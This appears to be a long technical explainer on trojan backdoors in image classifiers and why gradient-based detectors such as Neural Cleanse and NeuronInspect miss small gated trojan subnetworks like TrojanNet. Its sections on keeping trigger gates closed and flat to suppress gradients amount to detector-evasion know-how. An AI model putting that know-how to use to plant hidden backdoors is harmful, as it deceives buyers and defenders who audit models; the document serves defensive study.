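# Detecting small trojan subnetworks in neural networks with gradient-based and optimisation-based methods

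## Backdoors, gradients and what "small" means

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, which in an image classifier is usually one fixed class, the target class. On inputs without the trigger, it gives the outputs its user expects. Researchers also call a backdoor a "trojan", and *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) treats the two terms as interchangeable.

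A trojan subnetwork is the set of neurons and weights that recognise the trigger and change the output. The rest of the model, the host network, does the ordinary task. A trojan subnetwork can be as small as one neuron per layer. Many detection methods compute derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. These methods find some small trojan subnetworks easily and miss others completely. The number of neurons explains less of this difference than one might expect.

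### The BadNets example

The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a user who cannot afford to train a large network. The user either sends the network's design to an outside trainer and gets back the trained weights, or downloads a model that somebody else has trained. The user then tests the model on labelled images kept aside for this purpose and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. The attacker is the trainer, who mixed images with the trigger and a wrong label into the training data.

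Gu and colleagues first experimented with handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger did not receive the attacker's label.

Gu and colleagues then used photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the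 three backdoored networks, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. But for the network with the bomb backdoor, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user with an honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed that drop, but the user in this scenario accepts or rejects the network on its overall accuracy.

A defender usually has the model and a modest number of clean inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes this position. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, to test detectors. A third party develops the model, and the defender, as the buyer, has to check it after training, often with little or no access to the training data. The defender has white-box access, which means they can see all the weights and compute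 any derivative, but they do not know the trigger. Clean inputs do not contain the trigger, so good results on them are not evidence that the model has no backdoor.

A determined search can often find a small change to an image that fools a network with no backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, distinguish these adversarial perturbations, which work against an unmodified model, from backdoors, which require the attacker to change the model as well as the input. They define a backdoored model as one that supports a second task, on inputs with the trigger, alongside its main task. From the outside, the two look much alike. When a detector finds a patch that flips the predicted class, the defender must still decide whether someone planted that weakness. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI.

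The simplest picture of a backdoored model is two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other checks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the trigger checker override the classifier. Gu and colleagues use this picture for intuition, but their attacker may not alter the network's design, so training has to encode the trigger checker in the existing network's weights. In their digit networks, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. A traffic-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

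### The input gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class. Near a given image x₀, the score S behaves almost like a straight-line function of the pixels:

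S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + g · (x − x₀), where g = ∂S/∂x at x₀.

If the entry of g for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. This approximation is good only for small changes, but a trigger is often a large change to a few pixels.

Backpropagation computes all the entries of g in one pass, working backwards from the score. At each operation, it multiplies the derivative from the output side by the operation's local derivative and passes the product towards the input. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a Stanford course exercise, uses the function (a + b) · c with a = −2, b = 5 and c = −4. Going forward, the sum is 3 and the result is −12. Going backward, the derivative of the result with respect to the sum is c, which is −4, and addition passes that number unchanged to both a and b. As a check, raising a by 0.1 changes the result from −12 to −12.4,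 a difference of −0.4, which is −4 times 0.1.

This procedure works well on image classifiers because pixels vary continuously and every step from pixels to score has a usable derivative. Language models take discrete tokens as input, which makes the last step back to the input harder.

One rule of backpropagation matters more than the others for trojan subnetworks. Where a value feeds two branches, the backward pass adds the derivatives that come back along them. Suppose the target class's score is the sum of a host part H and a trojan part T, both of which read the same image. Then

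∂S/∂x = ∂H/∂x + ∂T/∂x,

and a detector that differentiates the score gets only the total. Say that at one pixel of a clean image the host contributes 0.8 and the trojan subnetwork 0.001. Backpropagation returns 0.801. An honest network whose only contribution is 0.801 gives the same figure, and nothing in the total separates the two. If the trojan subnetwork contributes 5 instead, the total is 5.8 and the pixel probably stands out. If it contributes −0.8, the two cancel and the pixel looks irrelevant.

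The same reasoning applies when the model combines the two parts in a more complicated way than adding them. Each path then contributes the product of its local derivatives to the gradient, and these contributions still add. A defender with white-box access could in principle differentiate the trojan subnetwork alone, but would first need to know which neurons belong to it, which is what the defender is trying to find out.

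### Neurons that pass little or no gradient

Each neuron in a network applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The function's local derivative scales the gradient that passes back through the neuron.

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has its threshold at z = 0. Its derivative, σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), is largest at the threshold, where it equals 0.25. It falls to about 0.0066 at z = −5 and about 0.000045 at z = −10, which is about 5,500 times smaller than at the threshold. For two neurons in a row at z = −10, the product of the derivatives is about two billionths. The derivative also becomes tiny far above the threshold, where the output stays near 1. A neuron is saturated when its output hardly responds to its input.

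The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is 1 in the positive range and 0 below it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, which switches on only when its input exceeds 10. At an input of 9.9 the output and gradient are both 0, while at 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. The gradient at 9.9 is the same as at −1,000, even though the neuron is much closer to switching on. Unlike a ReLU below zero, a saturated sigmoid still has a small derivative with the right sign, which a search could in principle follow.

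Changing the inputs one at a time does not reliably solve this problem. In another example from Shrikumar and colleagues, an output grows with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes the same point about gradients for whole subnetworks, where the output can depend crucially on an input even though the gradient with respect to that input is close to zero.

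Backdoors tend to produce this situation, because a backdoor that disturbed clean outputs would fail the user's accuracy test. Some part of the trojan subnetwork, the gate, usually stays near zero on clean inputs and switches on for the trigger. If the gate is a ReLU below zero, no gradient passes through it on a clean image, and the input gradient is exactly the host's. The trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network sit in a ReLU layer, so this applies to them wherever they are at zero. (The published activations are averages over many images, and some of these neurons may be slightly active on particular clean ones.)

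Some backdoors do leave evidence in gradients computed on clean inputs. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector for reinforcement-learning agents, which are networks trained by reward to act in an environment. In this case the environment was a simple world with lava to avoid. The detector computes the derivatives of the agent's outputs with respect to clean observations and feeds them to a second network, trained on agents already known to be clean or trojaned. It reached an AUC of 99%, and 98% in another environment without retuning. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned agent scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A defender with one suspect model and no labelled collection of agents could not train the second network.

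### Three senses of "small"

Papers on this subject call a backdoor small for different reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the plainest sense, a "small" trojan subnetwork has few parameters. TrojanNet, the module that Tang and colleagues attach to an unmodified host network, has 32 neurons in its hidden layers and 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, a widely used image classifier. "Small" can also mean that the subnetwork adds little to the input gradient on clean inputs, however many neurons it has. Or it can mean that only a small region of possible inputs activates the backdoor, so a slightly altered trigger no longer works. *Gradient Shaping* (2023) measures the size of this region with a "trigger effective radius", and argues that a smaller radius makes a backdoor harder to find by gradient-based search.

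None of these properties implies another, as a few invented components show. In these examples, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the corner pixels are dark in every clean image, as in the digit experiment.

| Component | Parameters | Gradient on a clean image | Share of corner-pixel settings that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU that switches on when one corner pixel exceeds 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
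| ReLU that switches on when four corner pixels add up to more than 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.26% |
| Four corner pixels that each add 10 times their brightness to the target score, when the target class starts 35 points behind | 4 | 10 at each pixel | 0.26% |
| A full second copy of the digit classifier with different labels, behind the four-pixel ReLU | about 281,000 | 0 | 0.26% |

The two middle components respond to exactly the same inputs and have almost the same number of parameters. On a clean image, the gradient of the component without a ReLU points to the trigger, while the gradient of the other is zero. The one-pixel ReLU also has zero gradient, but a defender who brightened the corner pixel at random would activate it half the time. The input gradient on clean images does not reveal the second copy of the classifier, but the copy is as large as the host, and anyone who looked at the architecture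 would spot it immediately.

The size of the trigger is a property of the input, not of the network, and does not show how many neurons the backdoor involves. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that one-pixel triggers often succeed more than 95% of the time. Some TrojAI triggers changed the colour of the whole image, for example with a sepia tone.

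### How detectors divide

Detectors fall roughly into three groups. Many differentiate with respect to the input. They start from clean images and use gradients to find a change that makes the network assign many of them to one class. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, searches for an unusually small patch that does this. Other detectors force hidden neurons to high values or disturb weights, then measure the effect on the output, so they depend less on gradients surviving back to the pixels. A third group examines only the weights, without running any inputs, and looks for unusual statistics, often by comparison with models known to be clean or trojaned. The groups overlap. Reese and colleagues classify neuron-based methods as trigger inversion because, after identifying a suspicious neuron, these methods use gradients to construct an input that activates it.

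## Neural Cleanse: searching for a trigger by gradient descent

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described a way to look for a backdoor using only the trained model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Many later detectors build on it. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline, so its early results are best treated as historical.

The method measures how large a change it takes to move every image into one class. Suppose a white 4×4 square in the corner makes a network label any traffic sign as a stop sign. Changing those 16 pixels is then enough for every image. For a class without a backdoor, the change has to overcome the real features of all the other signs, which usually takes many more pixels. Wang and colleagues write the first part as

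δ(all → t) ≤ |T|,

where δ(all → t) is the smallest change that moves all inputs to class t, and |T| is the size of the trigger. This holds whenever the trigger works on every input. That the other classes need a much larger change is only an expectation about typical networks, and the method fails where the expectation is wrong.

### The search

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Applying the candidate to an image x produces a new image x′:

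x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, pixel by pixel.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where it is 0, the image is unchanged; and values in between blend the two. The triggers of the time either replaced a pixel or left it alone, but the mask allows intermediate values so that gradient descent can adjust it in small steps.

For a class t, the search then minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

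over m and Δ, for the clean images x. Here f is the network and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives class t a high probability. |m| is the sum of all mask entries and λ sets how much a large mask costs. A high λ gives a small mask that may no longer work on every image, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images in class t. They repeat the search for every class.

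The chain rule shows where the network enters. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the modified image x′. Then, for one image and one pixel,

∂ℓ/∂m = g · (Δ − x), added up over the colour channels, and ∂ℓ/∂Δ = m · g.

Both derivatives depend on the network only through g. If g is zero at a pixel for every image, only the penalty acts on the mask entry for that pixel, and it shrinks the entry.

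The search has one advantage over inspecting gradients on clean images, because it computes g at the modified image. Take the ReLU from the previous section that switches on when four dark corner pixels add up to more than 3.5. A candidate with a white pattern and a mask of 0.5 at those pixels brings the sum to 2, so the ReLU passes no gradient. With a mask of 0.9 the sum is 3.6, the ReLU is on, and the search can follow its gradient. Whether the search finds this component therefore depends on whether it reaches a pattern and mask that switch the ReLU on.

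### Comparing the masks

The search always returns some mask, even for a clean network, so a single mask size means little. Wang and colleagues compare the sizes across classes. If L is the list of mask sizes, the anomaly index of class i is

index(i) = |L(i) − median(L)| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances |L(j) − median(L)| over all classes j. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when one value is extreme. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. The detector flags a class only if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

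Here is an invented example with ten classes.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 70 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 75 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 12 | 62 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 81 | 7 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 66 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 78 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 90 | 16 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 73 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 84 | 10 | 0.90 |

The median size is 74 and the MAD is 7.5, so the denominator is about 11.1. Class 3 stands out clearly. If its mask size were 55, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be 1.71 and the detector would classify the network as clean. The cut-off size in this example is about 52 and depends on how much the mask sizes of the other classes vary.

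The index also fails when many classes have backdoors. Suppose classes 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 have masks between 10 and 14, and the other five keep their sizes. The median falls in the gap between the two groups, at 44.5. Every class is far from it, so the MAD rises to 33.5 and the smallest mask gets an index of only 0.69.

With two classes, the index carries no information because it always equals 0.67, as Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each distance equals the MAD, and the index is 1/1.4826 whatever the sizes are.

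### The original results

Wang and colleagues used the BadNets method to train four backdoored networks, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. They also tested two face recognition networks from the earlier *Trojan Attack* work, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. Those triggers cover 7% of the image.

| Task | Classes | Attack success rate | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered mask | Clean classes also flagged |
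|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.9% | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 97.4% | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 97.0% | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the clean networks stayed below 2. The index separated the two groups completely, but the sample of networks was very small.

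In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared somewhere else, looked different, and was about 11 and 6 times smaller. Wang and colleagues think this attack cannot avoid side effects on other neurons, so many patterns set off the backdoor and the search finds the smallest. The method still identified the right class, which is enough for detection, but the mismatch between the triggers matters for repair. When they used the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to remove from the Trojan Square network, removing 30% of neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

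Running one search per class is slow. Searching the YouTube Face network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full analysis of the Trojan Attack networks could take up to 17 days. Stopping most searches early cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and still identified the right class.

### Why poisoned training usually leaves a gradient

A gradient search that starts near clean images has nothing to follow if the backdoor is completely inactive on them. Wang and colleagues tested networks whose backdoor neurons were partly active even on clean images. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger raised their activation and kept the top 1%, which were enough for the backdoor to work. In the digit network, the average activation of these neurons was 1.19 on clean images and 4.74 with the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, it was 42.86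 on clean images and 304.05 with the trigger. Across all six networks, the clean average was between 9% and 25% of the triggered one.

Some of these neurons must be on, and pass gradient, for some clean images, because the average is not zero. The search uses many images at once and can benefit from any image that turns a neuron on. The averages do not show how many images do so, and they cover only one layer.

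Training on poisoned data does little to keep backdoor neurons fully inactive on clean images. The loss penalises a wrong or uncertain label on a clean image, but a slightly active backdoor neuron adds almost nothing to the loss as long as the right class wins comfortably. Training also spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Although the top 1% were enough to activate the backdoor, Wang and colleagues had to remove close to 30% of the layer's neurons in the traffic-sign network to stop it. Some of the many overlapping routes from the trigger to the output therefore probably carry a gradient.

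The speed of the search is further evidence for this explanation. In the YouTube Face network, the infected class's rank by mask size settled after about 12 optimiser steps, so the gradient apparently pointed towards the shortcut almost from the start. The explanation applies to backdoors that a network learns from examples, and a component with deliberately chosen weights need not have any of these properties.

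### NeuronInspect: gradients without a search

If backdoored networks leave traces in the gradients on clean images, a defender could perhaps skip the search and inspect those gradients directly. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) takes this approach. For each class, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to a clean input image and treats the result as a heat map. It sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, keeping only the influences that raise the score. This can prevent some of the cancellation between the host and the trojan subnetwork.

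They expected the target class's heat map to concentrate on the trigger's location, whatever the image shows. They therefore compute three numbers for each class:

- the sum of all values in the heat map, which is low if it highlights few pixels
- the total response to a filter that detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which is low if the highlighted pixels form a compact area
- a measure of how much the heat maps differ between images, which is low if the same pixels light up every time. Huang and colleagues turn each map into black and white and combine the maps with exclusive-or, which for two maps leaves only the pixels where they disagree.

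A weighted sum of the three replaces the mask size, and the anomaly index works as before.

Huang and colleagues compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored traffic-sign networks, covering two trigger designs, two positions and five sizes. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20, with indices between 3.04 and 4.03. Neural Cleanse flagged only the target class in 11 networks, the target class and a clean one in two, only clean classes in two, and nothing in five. NeuronInspect also took about a tenth of the time, 54 seconds compared with 557.

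These results are good, but Huang and colleagues tested only one clean network per dataset, so the false alarm rate is nearly unknown. The clean digit network's index of 1.77 was also fairly close to the threshold. They weighted the sum differently for digits and for traffic signs, and a defender with a single suspect model has no obvious way to choose the weights. The choice matters because, on one traffic-sign network with a combined index of 4.03, the first two numbers alone detected nothing, and the third flagged two clean classes along with the right one.

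NeuronInspect also depends more heavily on the clean-image gradient than Neural Cleanse does. It computes its heat maps only on clean images, so if the gate is closed on all of them, the heat maps reflect only the host. Neural Cleanse modifies the images as it searches, which might open the gate.

### What the size comparison assumes

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, a perturbation that works on almost any image. A large enough patch exists for any image classifier. In their view, the method implicitly assumes that such patches are large in clean networks, while triggers are small. The objective does not include the number of neurons in a trojan subnetwork, so that number affects the result only through which patches work and the gradients the search uses.

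The trigger therefore has to be small compared with the patches for clean classes. Wang and colleagues tried larger white squares on 32×32 traffic signs and found that detection failed for squares larger than 14×14, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for YouTube Face, where clean classes needed larger masks. Huang and colleagues found that even with 12×12 triggers on traffic signs, Neural Cleanse flagged the right class in only one of four networks, where it also flagged a clean class.

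The method also depends on only a few classes having backdoors. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult with more than 8 infected classes out of 43. The method worked with up to 3 infected classes out of 10 for digits, 24 out of 65 for PubFig faces and 375 out of 1,283 for YouTube faces. Beyond the traffic-sign limit, only the outlier test failed. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and someone looking at the recovered triggers might well have noticed them.

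When one class has several triggers, a single search finds at most one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in a traffic-sign network and needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rate of each below 5%.

Finally, the method assumes that the trigger works on nearly all inputs, because it searches for a pattern that moves almost every clean image into the target class. A backdoor that responds to the trigger only on images of one class breaks this assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target class separately, and this worked on a digit network with one such backdoor. For N classes, it multiplies the running time by about N, which would turn the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face into most of a year.

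Another difficulty is that some clean classes are easier to reach than others. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that many false alarms were patches that were very large, scattered or placed over the main object, and added penalties for these to the objective. It also added a term that rewards a candidate trigger if the network still predicts the target class when the rest of the image is blanked out.

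### The 2022 evaluation on deeper networks

By 2022 the networks in common use were much deeper than most of those in the original tests. Qiu and colleagues reran the published code on four of these deeper architectures, using CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a set of German traffic signs. For each architecture and dataset, they trained one clean and one backdoored network. The trigger was a plain white shape covering 3.5% of the image, well within the method's assumptions, and it worked on more than 99% of images in every backdoored network.

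| Network | Layers | Parameters | Index on CIFAR-10 | Index on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | above 2 only with the backdoor | above 2 for both networks |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | below 2 for both networks | above 2 for both networks |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | below 2 for both networks | below 2 for both networks |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | below 2 for both networks | below 2 for both networks |

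Only one of the eight combinations gave a correct answer for both networks. In five the method missed the backdoor, and in two it flagged both the backdoored and the clean network. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method almost always fails on deeper, more complicated networks, but they still rate it the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

It is tempting to read this as a small backdoor getting lost in a large host, but the table does not support that. All four networks have between 33 and 43 million parameters, and the deepest has the fewest. The original results also include a much larger host. The PubFig network has the standard 16-layer VGG design, which comes to roughly 135 million parameters, and the method detected its backdoor. (Wang and colleagues had retrained only its last four layers, which may have made the backdoor easier to find.)

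Depth fits the results better, since all five misses are in networks with at least 101 layers. But the architecture type also changes with depth, and each combination has only one backdoored network. VGG19, the shallowest of the four, also failed on traffic signs. A proper test would keep the backdoor fixed and vary one property of the host network at a time.

As the networks got deeper, the recovered triggers looked less like the white shape and more like ordinary features of the target class. The search had found patches that produced the target class through the host network rather than the trojan subnetwork. The gradient may have led the search away from the real trigger even though the real trigger would have scored better on the objective. Or the host's own features may have allowed a patch that scored just as well, in which case a perfect search would fail too. Anyone who knows the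 real trigger could test which explanation is right by comparing its score with the recovered trigger's, but Qiu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Neural Cleanse as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run Neural Cleanse regularly. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, applies it, along with other standard methods, to an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives the now usual assessment that Neural Cleanse works against patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole input. The backdoor's strength also matters. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the anomaly index fell when the network had learned the backdoor more weakly.

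Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that are spread across an image, as Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP-Inspector*. They tested it on 50 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Of these, 40 had backdoors, and most of the triggers were faint changes to the entire image. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 4 of the 40 and flagged 140 clean classes across all 50. Its AUC was 0.495, about the same as guessing. The mask penalty favours a few strongly altered pixels, so it steers the search away from a faint change everywhere. The researchers' own detector, which drops the mask and limits how far each pixel may change, reached an AUC of 0.973. It also follows gradients back to the pixels, so a usable gradient existed, and much of the failure must have come from the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was searching for.

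Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, keep the mask and try to remove the host's contribution. They argue that a clean class can look suspicious because of its own strong features, while the target class has both its own features and the trigger. The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that scores an input y for class k as w(k) · y. In some such classifiers, training builds w(k) by adding up examples of class k, so the target class's w also contains a part from the poisoned images. If the search is limited to directions perpendicular to the class's own clean examples, every clean class scores exactly zero, while the target class keeps whatever part of the poisoned images lies outside the span of its clean examples.

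Deep networks do not have this structure, so Yang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the Neural Cleanse objective. The penalty grows as the modified images become more similar to clean examples of the candidate class in the network's internal features. It is meant to avoid results like those Qiu and colleagues saw in deep networks, where the recovered trigger looked like the target class. The method needs some clean examples of every class, and it can help only if the trojan subnetwork still provides a gradient when the penalty steers the search away from the host network's features.

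Even a harmless change to the weights can remove that gradient. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks before and after rounding their weights to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory. Before rounding, the candidate trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. After rounding, the candidate trigger for every class had a size of 27.9. The paper attributes this to flat stretches and jumps in the loss, where gradients do little to guide the search. The anomaly index becomes zero divided by zero when all ten sizes are identical, but a defender who looks at the sizes can see that the search has failed. A defender who has the original weights can run the search on those instead.

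## TrojanNet: a 32-neuron module that gradient detectors missed

In 2020, Tang and colleagues built a trigger checker as a separate network, which the BadNets attacker was not allowed to do. They left every weight of the host network as it was and added a small second network, TrojanNet, which reads one 4×4 patch of the image and responds to particular patterns in it. (Guo (2020), in *TrojanNet*, uses the same name for a different attack, which hides a malicious network inside a harmless one.)

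Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect both missed the module, which has only 32 hidden neurons. The gradient of the combined model suggests an explanation other than the module's small size, but the published tests support that explanation less firmly than their headline numbers imply.

### How the module behaves

TrojanNet has four hidden layers of eight neurons each, with about 350 weights and biases in total, and an output layer with one sigmoid neuron for each target class.

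On a clean patch, all the module's outputs stay close to zero and the host network determines the class. When the patch contains a trigger, one output rises to almost 1, and a final merge layer lets it override the host. Tang and colleagues report that the attack worked on 100% of triggered images in four image tasks, including 1,000-class ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

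The TrojanNet paper also tested the module on its own with random patches from clean test data. A patch passed only if every output stayed below 0.0001. Between 99.85% and 99.98% of patches passed, depending on the dataset.

### The gradient of a gated model

Tang and colleagues describe a backdoored model with a simplified equation. For one class and an input x,

y = g · h + f · (1 − h).

Here f is the host's output for the class, g is the trojan part's output, and h is the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. All three are functions of x. The model's output is f when h is 0 and g when h is 1.

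Write a prime for the derivative with respect to a pixel. The product rule gives

(g · h)′ = h · g′ + g · h′

and

(f · (1 − h))′ = (1 − h) · f′ − f · h′.

Adding these and collecting the two pieces that contain h′ gives the full gradient:

y′ = h · g′ + (g − f) · h′ + (1 − h) · f′.

When h = 0, the term h · g′ vanishes and the host's gradient f′ has full weight, but the term (g − f) · h′ remains. For the target class on a clean image of another class, g is close to 1 and f is close to 0, so g − f is close to 1 and the remaining term is approximately h′, the slope of the gate. The gate therefore hides the trojan part only if it is flat (h′ = 0) as well as closed (h = 0).

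The term that a closed gate removes, h · g′, may be zero anyway. If the trojan part always gives the same answer, g is constant, so g′ and h · g′ are zero whatever the gate does. The gradient could then show evidence of the trojan part only through the slope of the gate and, when the gate is partly open, a slight weakening of the host's gradient.

Tang and colleagues expand only the g · h half of the equation and note that h = 0 removes h · g′ but leaves g · h′. They report that training the module to stay silent on ordinary patches greatly reduced the gradient from its neurons in their experiments, but they do not derive this result or give measurements of the gradient.

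The gate cannot go below 0, so wherever it is exactly 0 and smooth, it is at its minimum and its slope must also be 0. But a sigmoid never reaches 0, and being close to 0 does not by itself guarantee a small slope. For example, a ReLU just past its threshold can output 0.0001 and still pass the full gradient.

For a sigmoid gate, the value and the slope are linked. If h = σ(z), where z is the weighted sum going into the gate, then

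h′ = h · (1 − h) · z′.

A nearly closed sigmoid is therefore nearly flat, unless z changes extremely fast with the pixel.

### A gate at −10 and a gate at −2

Suppose the trojan part always outputs g = 1 for the target class. On some clean image, the host gives this class f = 0.1, and its gradient at one trigger pixel is f′ = 1. The table shows the result for two gate positions and two values of z′.

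| z on the clean image | h | z′ | Gate's contribution, (g − f) · h′ | Host's contribution, (1 − h) · f′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.99995 | 1.0000 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.99995 | 1.0004 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 10 | 0.945 | 0.881 | 1.826 |

The total would be 1 without a backdoor, and it is practically the same with the gate at −10, even when z rises ten times as fast as the pixel. Natural differences between images would hide the change of 0.0004. The slope z′ would have to be about 24,000 to match the host's contribution.

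With the gate at −2 and z′ = 10, the gradient almost doubles, and a detector has a reasonable chance of noticing the pixel. With z′ = 1, however, the leaky gate makes the pixel look slightly less important. The gate adds 0.094, but because it is already partly open, it also removes 0.119 of the host's gradient, so the total is slightly below 1.

An attacker can pass the user's accuracy test without closing the gate as far as −10. With the gate at −2, the target class's output on this image rises from 0.10 to about 0.21, which would not change the prediction if the host is confident of another class. This fits the earlier evidence that backdoors learned from poisoned data are often partly active on clean images.

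### The real merge layer

The actual TrojanNet does not multiply anything by a gate. Its merge layer adds the module's output u and the host's output v for each class, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, divides the sum by 0.1 and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Before that softmax, the score of a class is 7u + 3v, so its gradient is

7u′ + 3v′.

The module's output neuron is a sigmoid, so the argument about a nearly closed gate also applies here. If u is below 0.0001, then u′ is below 0.0001 · z′, and the module adds less than 0.0007 · z′ to the gradient.

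Whether this is small depends on the host's contribution. The real design is more complicated than the simplified equation because the host applies its own softmax before the merge layer, so its output v is already a probability. When the host is confident that an image shows a stop sign, its probability for every other class is close to zero and hardly changes with the pixels, so the host's gradient for those classes can also be tiny.

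Suppose the host gives the target class a probability of 0.000001, and v′ is 0.00001. The host then contributes 0.00003. A module with u just under 0.0001 and z′ = 1 contributes about 0.0007, more than 20 times as much. If u is 0.00000001 instead, the module contributes about 1/400 as much as the host. Both modules would pass the silence test, so the published threshold does not determine whether the host or the module dominates the gradient.

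The extra softmax could also affect the detectors directly. Huang and colleagues designed NeuronInspect to replace a network's final softmax with a linear layer, so that one class's gradient does not depend on the other classes' scores. In TrojanNet, this replacement would leave the host's own softmax in place, which could weaken the gradients of all classes, including any without a backdoor. A clean host with the same merge layer would be a useful control, but Tang and colleagues do not report one.

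### The original detection test

Tang and colleagues tested both detectors on a network for German traffic signs. Versions of the network attacked with BadNets and Trojan Attack had an anomaly index above 2 with both detectors, but the index for the TrojanNet version was close to that of the clean network. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the reduced gradient from the module's neurons.

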